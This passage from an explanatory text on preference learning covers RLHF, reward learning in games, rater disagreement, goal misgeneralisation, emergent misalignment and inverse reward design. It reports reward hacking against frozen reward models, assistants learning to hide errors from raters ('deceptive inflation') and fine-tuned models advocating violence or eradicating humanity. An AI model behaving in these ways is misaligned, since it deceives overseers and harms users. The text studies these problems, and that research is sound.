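where the old probability comes from the model trained on demonstrations. An answer that has become ten times as likely loses 2.3 times the weight. The developers choose the weight, and with it how far they trust the reward model on answers unlike those that people compared.

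Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and they even preferred a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. Other contractors, who had produced no training data and taken no screening test, preferred InstructGPT about as often, but they came from the same two hiring firms. Ouyang and colleagues claim only that the method can align a model with a specific group of people for a specific use, not that their contractors, researchers or customers are the right people to ask.

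### Demonstrations and comparisons in Atari games

Researchers had developed much of this method on games. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine Atari games without showing them the score. Each agent first imitated an expert game tester, then played on its own while an annotator compared pairs of clips about 1.7 seconds long. A reward model learned from up to 6,800 of these comparisons. In most runs the annotator was a program that preferred the clip with the higher game score, so the researchers could check the learned rewards against the true ones.

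Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games, even with only about 1,000 comparisons, and it beat human players at Pong and Enduro. Comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where a player has to do many things right before earning any points. An agent that moves at random in such games never does anything worth preferring, but a demonstration shows it where to go. Demonstrations can also hurt performance. Adding them made the agent worse at Enduro, where the expert played poorly. In Breakout, automatically ranking the expert's clips above the agent's hurt performance because the expert hadn't used the strong strategy of tunnelling behind the wall.

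Human annotators did about as well as the program in most games but clearly worse in three. They tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. They meant this to help, but the agent got stuck repeating whatever had earned approval. In Montezuma's Revenge, annotators also penalised dying, which doesn't lower the game score. Ibarz and colleagues count this penalty as misalignment because they measure success by the score, though someone who dislikes seeing the character die might not call it a mistake.

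The researchers also froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents against them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward climbed while the true score collapsed, because the agents had found behaviour that the model wrongly scored highly. This is *reward hacking*, raising the measured reward without doing what the designers wanted. It persisted only when the feedback was frozen, because annotators who kept comparing new clips saw the exploit soon after it appeared and ranked it lower. That worked for short clips of simple games, where an annotator could see that something had gone wrong.

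### How people judge a clip

Comparisons can reveal more than behaviour does. Two players may jump a gap in the same way, one to land safely and the other for the thrill. If each compares a clip of a landing with a clip of a fall, the first prefers the landing and the second has no preference. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 proof by Skalse and colleagues that unlimited comparisons determine the total reward of every possible course of events, up to a constant, and therefore the best policy. The proof assumes that people see everything that happened and choose by the Bradley–Terry formula applied to summed rewards.

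People may not add up rewards when they compare clips. Suppose the castle is ten steps away, and each step the companion takes before reaching it has a reward of −1. One clip shows the companion taking two steps towards the castle, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips sum to −2, so the usual model predicts that raters will be split evenly, but most of us would prefer the first clip.

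Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge a clip by its regret, the reward that its decisions gave up. When actions have certain outcomes,

regret = best total from the start − (sum of rewards in the clip + best total from where it ends)

The regret is −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0 for the first clip and −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4 for the second. With regret in place of summed reward, the formula predicts that 98% of raters prefer the first clip. An algorithm that models raters as adding up rewards can fit that figure only by making each step towards the castle worth 2 more than a step away. The companion would still reach the castle in this level, but in a level where the quickest path first leads away from the castle, the same rewards could keep it from setting out.

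Knox and colleagues collected comparisons from people in a grid-based game and found that regret predicted them better than summed reward did, and also led to better policies. But using regret means assuming that raters recognise good decisions, which is doubtful in a game they don't know well. Raters might also respond to luck. A clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket scores well on summed reward but badly on regret, because the purchase was a bad decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on how the researcher asks.

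The two models agree when both clips start from the same situation, run to the end of the task, and involve no chance. Comparing two complete answers to the same question nearly meets these conditions, so the problem should matter less for single chat replies than for excerpts from a long game or a long task done by an AI agent.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Long tasks also make it harder for raters to see everything an assistant does. It may read web pages or run programs in the background while the rater sees only a summary. Lang and colleagues analyze an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages, while the rater reads only the log.

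A made-up example shows how this goes wrong. A failed installation is worth −5 to the user if the error message is visible and −6 if it is hidden, since a hidden fault is harder to repair. Leaving the computer alone is worth 0. When the rater sees an empty log, they think there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it did nothing, so they value the log at 0.1 × (−6) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.6. This is far above the −5 for a visible error, so training on such comparisons teaches the assistant to hide its errors. The rater would prefer the visible error only if they thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 83%.

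Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, where the policy looks better than the best policy would because the rater overestimates it more. The model that learned to lie about booking a ticket did the same.

Suspicious raters cause a different problem. If a successful installation normally prints no message, a rater who takes silence to mean the assistant did nothing will reward it for printing long logs that nobody wants to read. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, and compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that they worked instead of discussing what to do next. They prove that if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, and training on the rater's judgements produces a suboptimal policy, that policy must show at least one of the two faults.

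Giving the algorithm information about what raters can see and believe helps in some cases. In four small simulations, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version given the rater's beliefs found it in three, once by luck. It failed in the remaining simulation because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so comparing logs cannot reveal how much the user would mind the suppression. Paying some raters to inspect the whole record would reveal this, but it costs more.

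### Raters who disagree

So far we have treated the raters as one person. Suppose the studio asks 100 players to compare two versions of the companion. Version A skips the explanation of the controls and version B gives it. Sixty experienced players slightly prefer A, which is worth 1 more to each of them than B. Forty new players get lost without the explanation, so A costs each of them 5. If everyone picks the version they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the fitted scores put it ahead by

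ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

But the total is higher for B, because 60 × 1 − 40 × 5 = −140. If A made each new player worse off by only 0.1 instead of 5, the total would be higher for A by 56. The scores would be exactly the same in both cases, because the comparisons record which version each player prefers and not by how much.

Inconsistent choices would reveal some of this. If the players chose by the Boltzmann formula with β at 1, the experienced players would pick A only 73% of the time and the new players almost never. A would win 44% of the comparisons, and B would score 0.24 higher than A. That order is correct, but the gap is much smaller than the average loss of 1.4 per player.

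*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's judgements but isn't available to the reward model. Here, the hidden context is whether the player is new. In the paper's example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly well-off students, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns not to mention the grant, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

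They prove that fitting Bradley–Terry scores to pooled comparisons ranks the options by *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that each option wins against the others. With two options this is a majority vote, but with more, the ranking of any two can depend on which other options the developer included. Suppose the studio adds version C, which explains the controls in a long lecture. Experienced players rank the versions A, B, C, and new players rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of comparisons against each of the others. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so B gets the highest score even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

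The experienced players could get A back by claiming to prefer C to B, which would cut B's average to 40%. Raters who care about the result therefore have a reason to lie.

The fitted scores rank options by their average value if people's departures from that average follow the same random pattern for every option. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee this ranking in general from comparisons alone. Their method aims to detect disagreement by giving each answer a spread of possible scores, which is wide where people seem to be judging by different standards. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had picked the more helpful of two answers and others the less harmful. The data given to the reward models didn't show which standard had been used. They checked how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed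 to trick a chatbot into misbehaving.

| Training data and scoring | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness judgements only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness judgements only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score per answer | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, spread of scores, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, spread of scores, using the worst 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

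The spread helped only when the researchers scored each answer pessimistically. This makes sense for jailbreaks, where one strong objection should count for a lot, but as a general rule it would let 2% of raters veto an answer everyone else liked.

How much raters disagree depends on who they are and what they discuss. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and linked each person's ratings to a detailed profile. Participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, many about personal values or controversial subjects. At the start of each conversation, they rated answers from up to four models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Unlike comparisons, such ratings record how strongly people feel, but two people who like an answer equally may rate it differently.

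Different groups of people often ranked different models highest. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. Some of this variation may be chance, since random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings. Rankings also varied by subject, and one model did well on controversial topics but poorly when people could ask about anything.

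Kirk and colleagues then simulated having a small group choose one model for everyone. In the US sample, choosing by the ratings of 100 men gave worse results for the population than choosing by the ratings of 100 representative people. Using the ratings of 100 white participants raised the average across the population but left non-white participants worse off. Even the most popular model was the first choice of only 45% of the Americans who saw it alongside up to three others, so no choice of raters would have made a single model everyone's favourite.

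These figures probably overstate disagreement about everyday requests, because the researchers steered people towards contentious subjects. They may also understate disagreement worldwide, since all the participants were English-speaking online workers, and most were white, Western and educated.

### Written principles and AI judges

Laboratories can avoid some of this pooling by collecting judgements on different standards separately. In 2025, Han and colleagues at Meta had expert annotators judge helpfulness and safety separately, with a different set of prompts for each. This makes it clear which standard each judgement reflects. Annotators still differ, and developers still have to decide how much weight to give safety relative to helpfulness when they add the two scores.

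Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies heavily on written principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have, and lists several Claude models among its authors. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude uses these principles during training to criticise and revise its own answers. Anthropic says in its announcement of the document that Claude also writes training conversations and answers, and ranks possible answers, for use in training later versions. Experiments described on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog move further from human judgement of single answers. Researchers trained a model on documents written by other language models, including fictional stories and direct descriptions of Claude, and then on a small set of chat transcripts.

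An AI judge can compare far more answers than 40 contractors can, and written principles are easier for the public to criticise than thousands of private judgements. But the rankings then depend on the preferences of the people who write the principles and on how the model interprets them. A single judge also produces less visible disagreement, which could make a contentious ranking look settled. Kirk and colleagues suggest using datasets such as theirs to check AI judges against a wider range of people.

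With either kind of judge, curated data has advantages over raw logs. A developer can ask two people to judge the same answer, and can record who they are. Annotators can approve of a correct refusal, which users seldom rate positively. A developer can also pay for judgements on rare but dangerous requests, provided someone at the company has thought of the danger. Meta did this by writing adversarial prompts for its safety model. A log contains such requests only if users happen to make them.

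## What happens when the training data are narrower than the task

Selecting data gives a developer more control over what a system learns, but a selection also leaves things out. Suppose the studio pays an expert to record 300 walks through the tunnel, so that the companion can learn to lead players to the castle. Even if every walk is flawless, the collection can mislead the companion in three ways:

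- Some situations never occur in it. Every walk starts in the village, so the companion has no example of reaching the tunnel from the far side of the hill.
- Some cue coincides with the goal. A lantern hangs at the mouth of the tunnel in every level the expert played, so the companion may learn to walk towards lanterns.
- The companion may draw a wider lesson than the studio meant. The expert ignored villagers who called for help, to save time, and the companion may learn to ignore anyone who needs help, including the player.

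Recording another 3,000 walks the same way wouldn't fix any of this, because they would have the same starting point, lanterns and ignored villagers.

### Situations that never occur in the data

*Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes work at Microsoft on Bleeding Edge, an online game in which two teams of four fight each other. Each player starts the match at one of four points on a small island and runs for about ten seconds to one of three jump pads, which throw players onto different parts of the main island. The researchers wanted an agent that always used the pad they chose. Anyone can check whether it did, so the task is a convenient stand-in for styles of play that a designer would recognise but couldn't write down as a reward function.

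The agent saw only the screen and operated a virtual game controller. It first learned by behaviour cloning from 9,875 hours of ordinary play. In 1,000 test runs it reached one of the three pads 56% of the time, most often the middle one, which human players also favour. An agent that pressed buttons at random never reached a pad.

A success rate of 56% may seem low, given that the recordings contained thousands of runs to jump pads. Jelley and colleagues think differences between training and the test probably caused many of the failures. In the test, the agent always played a ninja character, while the recordings covered all thirteen characters. It also started each test with an empty memory, whereas in training it could usually draw on the previous three seconds of play.

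They then selected 300 successful runs, 100 to each pad, all by players using the ninja, and trained the agent further on these. Its success rate rose to 89%, and it used the three pads about equally often. An agent trained on the 300 runs alone failed about twice as often. If it missed the pad and hit the wall behind, it kept running into the wall, because nobody in the selected runs had missed. The agent trained on ordinary play first could sometimes turn round and try again. This observation is only anecdotal, but it makes sense, since ordinary players make mistakes and recover from them.

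The researchers next trained a reward model on comparisons between runs. They used 1,000 of the agent's 2,400 new runs for training and the rest for testing. A program ranked runs that reached the chosen pad first, runs that reached another pad second, and runs that reached no pad last. Within each group, it ranked shorter runs higher. After training on about 100 comparisons, a Bradley–Terry reward model built on the agent's own network matched the program's rankings on over 90% of pairs. A person could make about 100 comparisons in less than an hour.

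Trained by reinforcement learning against this kind of reward model, the agent reached the left-hand pad consistently after about a day of play. Its success rate for the right-hand pad stalled near 40%, although the two tasks look equally hard and the reward models were about equally accurate for both. The researchers found the cause by plotting where the agent's earlier runs had started. Only 1% of its successful runs to the right-hand pad had started on the right.

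As in Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to succeed occasionally before reinforcement learning could improve it. Suppose it reached the right-hand pad in 30% of all runs, about a third of its successes. It would then have done so in more than half of the runs that began on the left but only about 1 in 170 of those that began on the right. An agent that mastered only the left-hand starts would succeed half the time, so a stall near 40% fits this explanation. The researchers had balanced their 300 runs by pad, but this didn't ensure that the agent would learn to reach every pad from every start.

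They addressed this with an extra round of cloning, which they call *preference fine-tuning*. The reward model scored the 1,000 training runs, and the agent learned to copy the best 20% before reinforcement learning began. With the same amount of play as before, it reached the right-hand pad nearly every time. Few of the copied runs can have started on the right, so the agent presumably learned to head for that pad from the other starts and did the same when it started on the right. The final result used about 500,000 comparisons, one for each possible pair of runs. A designer who made only 100 comparisons would probably get a less reliable agent.

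To check their explanation, Jelley and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning to the original agent, which had never trained on the 300 selected runs. It improved more evenly for the two pads, which supports the idea that the selection had removed some of the varied behaviour the agent needed later. But it learned more slowly and ended with a lower success rate, because it lacked the competence the other agent had gained from the selected runs.

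A program generated the comparisons, so the study provides limited evidence about human preferences. A person would sometimes misjudge a run or change their mind, and a designer may not know what style they want until they see it. The program had a complete preference from the start, so the experiment tests whether training can pass a known preference on to an agent, which is easier than finding out what somebody wants.

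One reward model in the study, which used a random encoding of the screen instead of the agent's network, failed in a different way. Its accuracy for the right-hand pad fell to about 20%, much worse than guessing, as it received more comparisons. Of the successful runs to that pad, 84% began at the same starting point on the left. The researchers suspect that the model learned to favour short runs from that point instead of runs to the pad.

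### Cues that coincide with the goal

An agent can make the same kind of mistake even when its reward is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for touching the coin, which also ends the level. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

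The agent became good at reaching the coin. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully. But it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end, because it had learned to move right.

Training could not have revealed this, because moving right and going to the coin earned the same reward in every training level:

| Agent that finishes the level | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin somewhere else |
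|---|---|---|
| Goes to the coin | 10 | 10 |
| Runs to the right | 10 | 0, unless it hits the coin on the way |

The agent would have passed a test on thousands of new levels if the program that generated them still put the coin at the end. Such a test shows whether an agent can handle unfamiliar obstacles, but it can't show whether the agent is pursuing the coin or the end of the level, because both are in the same place.

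Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. In new conditions the agent keeps its skills but pursues a goal that earns little reward. This differs from the reward hacking of the Atari agents that trained against frozen reward models, because those agents scored highly on the reward they had. The researchers argue that goal misgeneralisation can be more dangerous than simple incompetence, because a capable agent can pursue the wrong goal effectively.

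One proposed test of whether such an agent has a goal works like inverse reinforcement learning, with an artificial agent in place of the person. It compares how probable a recorded path would be if the agent were pursuing one of a list of goals with how probable it would be if the agent were following a rule with no goal. In a small grid, an agent that walked steadily to where its target used to be had a probability above 0.999 of being goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for an agent that had memorised a route and moved at random when put somewhere new. The calculation is too slow for large games, and it needs a list of possible goals.

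Even in CoinRun, it is hard to tell which goal the agent learned. "Move right" and "go to the wall at the end" normally produce the same behaviour, so the researchers made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and walked through it every time, which suggests the goal was "move right". But the agent also contained a second network, used in training to estimate how much reward was coming. Its estimates peaked just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them, so the two networks had learned different substitutes for the coin.

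Agents learned mistaken goals in other games too. In one maze, the agent trained on levels where the reward was a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it then chose the gem 89% of the time. This is a mistake only if the designer cared about shape, which nothing in training had indicated. In another game, the agent earned points for opening chests and needed a key for each one. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent still made an extra effort to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Similarly, a companion that learned from players who were always short of arrows might keep collecting arrows long after the player had enough.

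These results extend the problem of the cliff road that passes both a fine view and an arrow shop. Even an agent that receives the true reward at every step can learn the wrong goal, because the reward can't distinguish the right goal from a wrong one that leads to the same behaviour in every level the agent plays.

Once somebody has noticed the coincidence, a small change to the training data can break it. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels made the CoinRun agent much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that coins spread over the last 20% of each level were enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But how much variety is needed depends on the game. Langosco and colleagues also used a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right-hand corner. When they enlarged the area where the cheese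 could appear, the agent kept relying on location until that area was quite large.

Success rates can also make the problem look smaller than it is. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%, so the standard agent may only have been a little better at avoiding monsters and lava. The study also tested ACE, an algorithm that kept learning, without reward, in levels where the coin had been moved. The ACE agent turned back for coins in situations where the standard agent stayed stuck at the end. Seeing new situations can therefore help even without feedback on what is good in them, though the developer still has to supply them.

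### Lessons wider than the curator meant

Language models can learn far more from a narrow dataset than its curator meant to teach. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and the answer didn't mention. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated eradicating humanity.

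Two controls help to show what caused the broad misbehaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on correct code for the same requests and saw no such misbehaviour, so training on code alone doesn't cause it. Betley and colleagues had also tried a dataset in which users asked for insecure code for educational purposes. They found no broad misbehaviour, which suggests that the security flaws mattered only when users hadn't asked for them.

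Wang and colleagues found the same effect with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong answers about car maintenance, GPT-4o was asked for ways to make money and suggested ideas such as robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice in the same fields did not have this effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and it is also harder to catch when checking data by hand.

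The misbehaviour is common in these experiments but far from constant. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three fine-tuned models on 168 questions outside the subject of their training, with eight answers per question. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8% after medical training, 34.5% after financial training and 27.3% after sports training.

#### Why a narrow dataset has broad effects

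To look for an explanation inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many features. They identified features that became more active after training on bad data, then strengthened or weakened the most promising ones to see how the answers changed. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named the "toxic persona", responds to text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

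Their explanation is that a language model learns from its initial training text to imitate many kinds of character, including some who would write insecure code or give reckless advice. Further training on such answers can strengthen one of these characters, since that makes the answers more probable, and the model also takes on the character's other habits.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four models whose weights are public. Strengthening a single feature made up to 62% of answers misaligned. The researchers searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

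On this account, the problem resembles the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning. Many kinds of author could have written the insecure code, including a careless beginner, and the dataset doesn't determine which one the model should imitate. The educational control also fits this account, because a teacher who supplies a flawed example on request needn't be malicious.

Training a model by reward can have the same effect. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, for giving wrong answers in one field, and it became misaligned more broadly. Its reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona. A reward is a single number, which contains much less information than a written answer, so they suggest the model already had a misaligned way of behaving that was easy to bring out.

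Other researchers put more weight on how long training lasts. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The models mastered the narrow task first and became misaligned later, so in most cases stopping early avoided the problem while keeping over 90% of the task performance. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different training schedules and found none that clearly gave better behaviour for the same fit to the training data. The two results are compatible if stopping early works by slightly reducing the fit. Zhang and colleagues could also use a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict which questions it would later answer badly, which suggests that the outcome depends on what the model has already learned as well as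 on the new data.

#### How robust the effect is

Domingues and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, training eight open models on each of 13 datasets. For 12 of these, they also trained on good answers to the same prompts. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, using questions from outside the subject of the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

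shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model that deceives in 50% of cases before training and 75% afterwards has a shift of 0.5, because its deception rate rose by half of the 50 percentage points it could have risen. The average shift ranged from 0.001 to 0.565 across models and was near zero for models trained on the good answers.

The researchers saw no clear relationship between a model's size and how strongly it was affected, whereas *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that larger models are affected more. The worst result came from a model with only 14 billion parameters. That model also lost nearly 7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect reduced ability. One model was almost unaffected, but it has an unusual design, and the training method may have reached only part of its network. The researchers trained each combination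 once and relied on AI judges, so small differences between models could be due to chance or to quirks in the judges' scoring.

The choice of questions also matters a great deal. In these eight models, the insecure-code data produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions that most studies use, so a study that asked only those questions would have missed the 0.18 shift in discrimination.

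*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) adds that the effect is sensitive to superficial properties of the data. In its experiments, a few good examples at first seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of the apparent improvement came from differences in answer length. The original effect has appeared in too many studies to be a simple error, but its size in any one experiment is a poor guide to what would happen with another model or dataset.

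#### Adding good data can hide the problem

A natural response to a narrow dataset is to add broader data. Wang and colleagues found that when they mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared only when 75% of the code was insecure, but for health advice 25% bad answers was enough. Training a misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code also reduced its misalignment score to almost zero.

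Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show that a low score can be misleading. They trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then tested them on the usual questions with and without an added instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python text. The instruction was harmless but resembled the training data.

| Share of insecure code | Misaligned answers, usual questions | Misaligned answers, Python format |
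|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations also misbehaved when a prompt contained cues related to code. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational dataset likewise gave misaligned answers when the test questions resembled its training prompts.

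In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked what to do when bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about a fishing trip. The bad behaviour had spread beyond recipes but was still linked to fish. Because none of the good recipes were for fish, training on them suppressed the bad behaviour in other contexts but not when fish came up.

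Developers can also try to change how a model interprets bad examples. In *inoculation prompting*, they add a statement to the training prompts that permits the bad behaviour, such as one allowing the model to cheat on a coding task. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, this removed misalignment on the usual questions, but prompts similar in form to the added statement could still trigger it, even when their meaning was the opposite. Training on the model's own answers, or including its reasoning, reduced this misalignment but did not remove it.

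### Treating a reward function as limited evidence

Inoculation prompting gives a system some context for its data. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies a similar idea to hand-written reward functions. A designer writes a reward function with certain situations in mind, so it is good evidence of what they want in those situations but may not be evidence of what they want in others.

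In one example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target, expecting it to meet only dirt paths and grass. Her reward function in one version of the experiment gives +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice never considered. If it takes her function literally, it has no reason to avoid the lava and may drive into it.

Inverse reward design treats Alice's function as a choice she made, in the way IRL treats a player's actions. It assumes that

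P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in training)

"In training" here means in the environment Alice had in mind, and β describes how good she is at writing reward functions. From the function she wrote, the robot infers a probability for each possible true reward. The training environment has no lava, so a true reward that heavily penalises lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour there. Alice's function is equally good evidence for both, so the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

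Suppose the robot has ten steps and receives the target's reward for each step it spends there. It can cross three squares of lava and spend seven steps at the target, or go round by six squares of dirt and spend four. The dirt route is worth 6 × 0.1 + 4 = 4.6. If the robot considers three possible rewards for a square of lava equally likely, the totals are:

| Reward per square of lava | Across the lava | Round by the dirt |
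|---|---|---|
| +5 | 22 | 4.6 |
| 0 | 7 | 4.6 |
| −5 | −8 | 4.6 |
| Average | 7 | 4.6 |
| Worst case | −8 | 4.6 |

A robot that accounts for its uncertainty but maximises average reward still crosses the lava, because the good and bad possibilities cancel out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the one over dirt.

A cautious robot can still drive into lava if its sensor reports the absence of lava instead of its presence. Training was equally uninformative about this signal, so the uncertain ±5 now applies to every square without lava. The worst case is −28 for the route across the lava and −45.4 for the dirt route around it, so the robot chooses the lava. To avoid this, the robot has to compare each route with some reference. In the researchers' tests, the best reference was the robot's typical behaviour in training,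 which makes familiar behaviour the default. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to compute a cautious policy, including taking the worst case separately for each situation or once for the whole route.

The same method can deal with cues that coincide in training. In another test, the robot had two sensors that always agreed during training, but one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. Alice's function relied on only one sensor, though a function that relied on the other would have worked just as well in training. The cautious robot therefore went to a target that both sensors recognised.

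The robot avoided lava reliably when its sensors identified each type of ground. In a harder test, it had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. The method still worked well when the reward was based directly on those numbers. It did much worse when a program first classified every square as dirt, grass or target, because the program sometimes labelled lava as target, which kept the robot from becoming uncertain about it. Similarly, a companion whose software labels every unfamiliar character as a villager won't be prompted to treat any of them with caution.

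### The cost of caution and the cost of broader data

If Alice had put lava in the training environment, she would have noticed the problem and given lava a penalty. Collecting broader data is the simpler remedy, and it trains the system to act correctly instead of only cautiously. But someone has to anticipate what the data are missing. The 2% of CoinRun levels with a moved coin were easy to make because the researchers already knew that the coin's position was the problem.

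A developer can instead collect data broad enough that nobody has to foresee each gap, but this takes much more computation. Training on 9,875 hours of Bleeding Edge took eight processors about four days, while training on the 300 selected runs took four processors less than an hour. Few studios have that much recorded play for a new game. The recordings also include the habits of beginners and malicious players, which the developer then has to train away. A broader dataset can also make a fault harder to find without removing it, as happened when insecure code was mixed with helpful conversations.

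Inverse reward design can work without anyone foreseeing lava, but the robot has to know what the training environment was like. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) makes explicit that the robot must also know which other reward functions the designer could have written. It then has to work out how it would behave under many of these, which is slow even in a small grid. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the robot can observe. The method can't be applied directly to the CoinRun agent or to a language model trained on insecure code, because neither has an explicit reward function from which it plans.

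Caution can also make a system avoid unfamiliar things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. A companion that avoided every new road would never take a player through the tunnel for the first time.

Whether planning for the worst case is worthwhile depends on what is at stake. If a player has to carry a dying ally to the healer and every recorded walk was peaceful, a companion that plans this way takes the tunnel, and the player loses at most one evening's view. But this works only if the programmer has listed the ally's life among the things a player might care about, and has ruled out players who want the ally dead.

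## Experiments that compare choices with stated preferences

The companion could also ask the player what they want. In one sentence, the player can say how to handle a dying ally or an unfamiliar road, even if the log contains nothing similar. But this works only if the player can put the preference into words and the companion interprets them correctly. Four studies from 2026 compare what people say with what they choose. They reach different conclusions about which to trust, partly because they measure success differently.

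### Choices and prompts about lotteries

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked 267 adults in the United States to make 13 choices, each between two lotteries. Each person then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to make such choices for them. They could look back at their choices while writing and had to spend at least a minute on the prompt.

The researchers set up two agents for each person, both built on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5. The choice agent received the 13 choices, and the prompt agent received the prompt. The person then made 13 new choices, and both agents predicted them. Subjects had a reason to write a good prompt, because the agent's decisions could determine their bonus. They didn't know that the researchers would check the agents against their new choices, so they had no reason to choose in line with what they had written.

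| What the predictor had to go on | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard economic model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

The difference between 74% and 71% is statistically significant, but it amounts to less than half a question out of 13. It looks larger when compared with the 65% scored by an agent that knew nothing about the person. Choices improved on that score by nine points and prompts by six.

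Two choices were as informative as the prompt if they came from the harder questions. In the easy questions one lottery was plainly better, so most people presumably picked it, and their choices revealed little about their preferences. The economic model did about as well as the choice agent, so the language model was no better at interpreting the choices, although it has the advantage that it can also read a prompt.

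The test favoured choices in one respect, because a log of past choices is most useful when new decisions resemble the old ones. Two of the new questions repeated old ones with ten times the money at stake, and several others were slight variations. A prompt might do better on unfamiliar kinds of decision, but this experiment didn't include any.

### Why the prompts did worse

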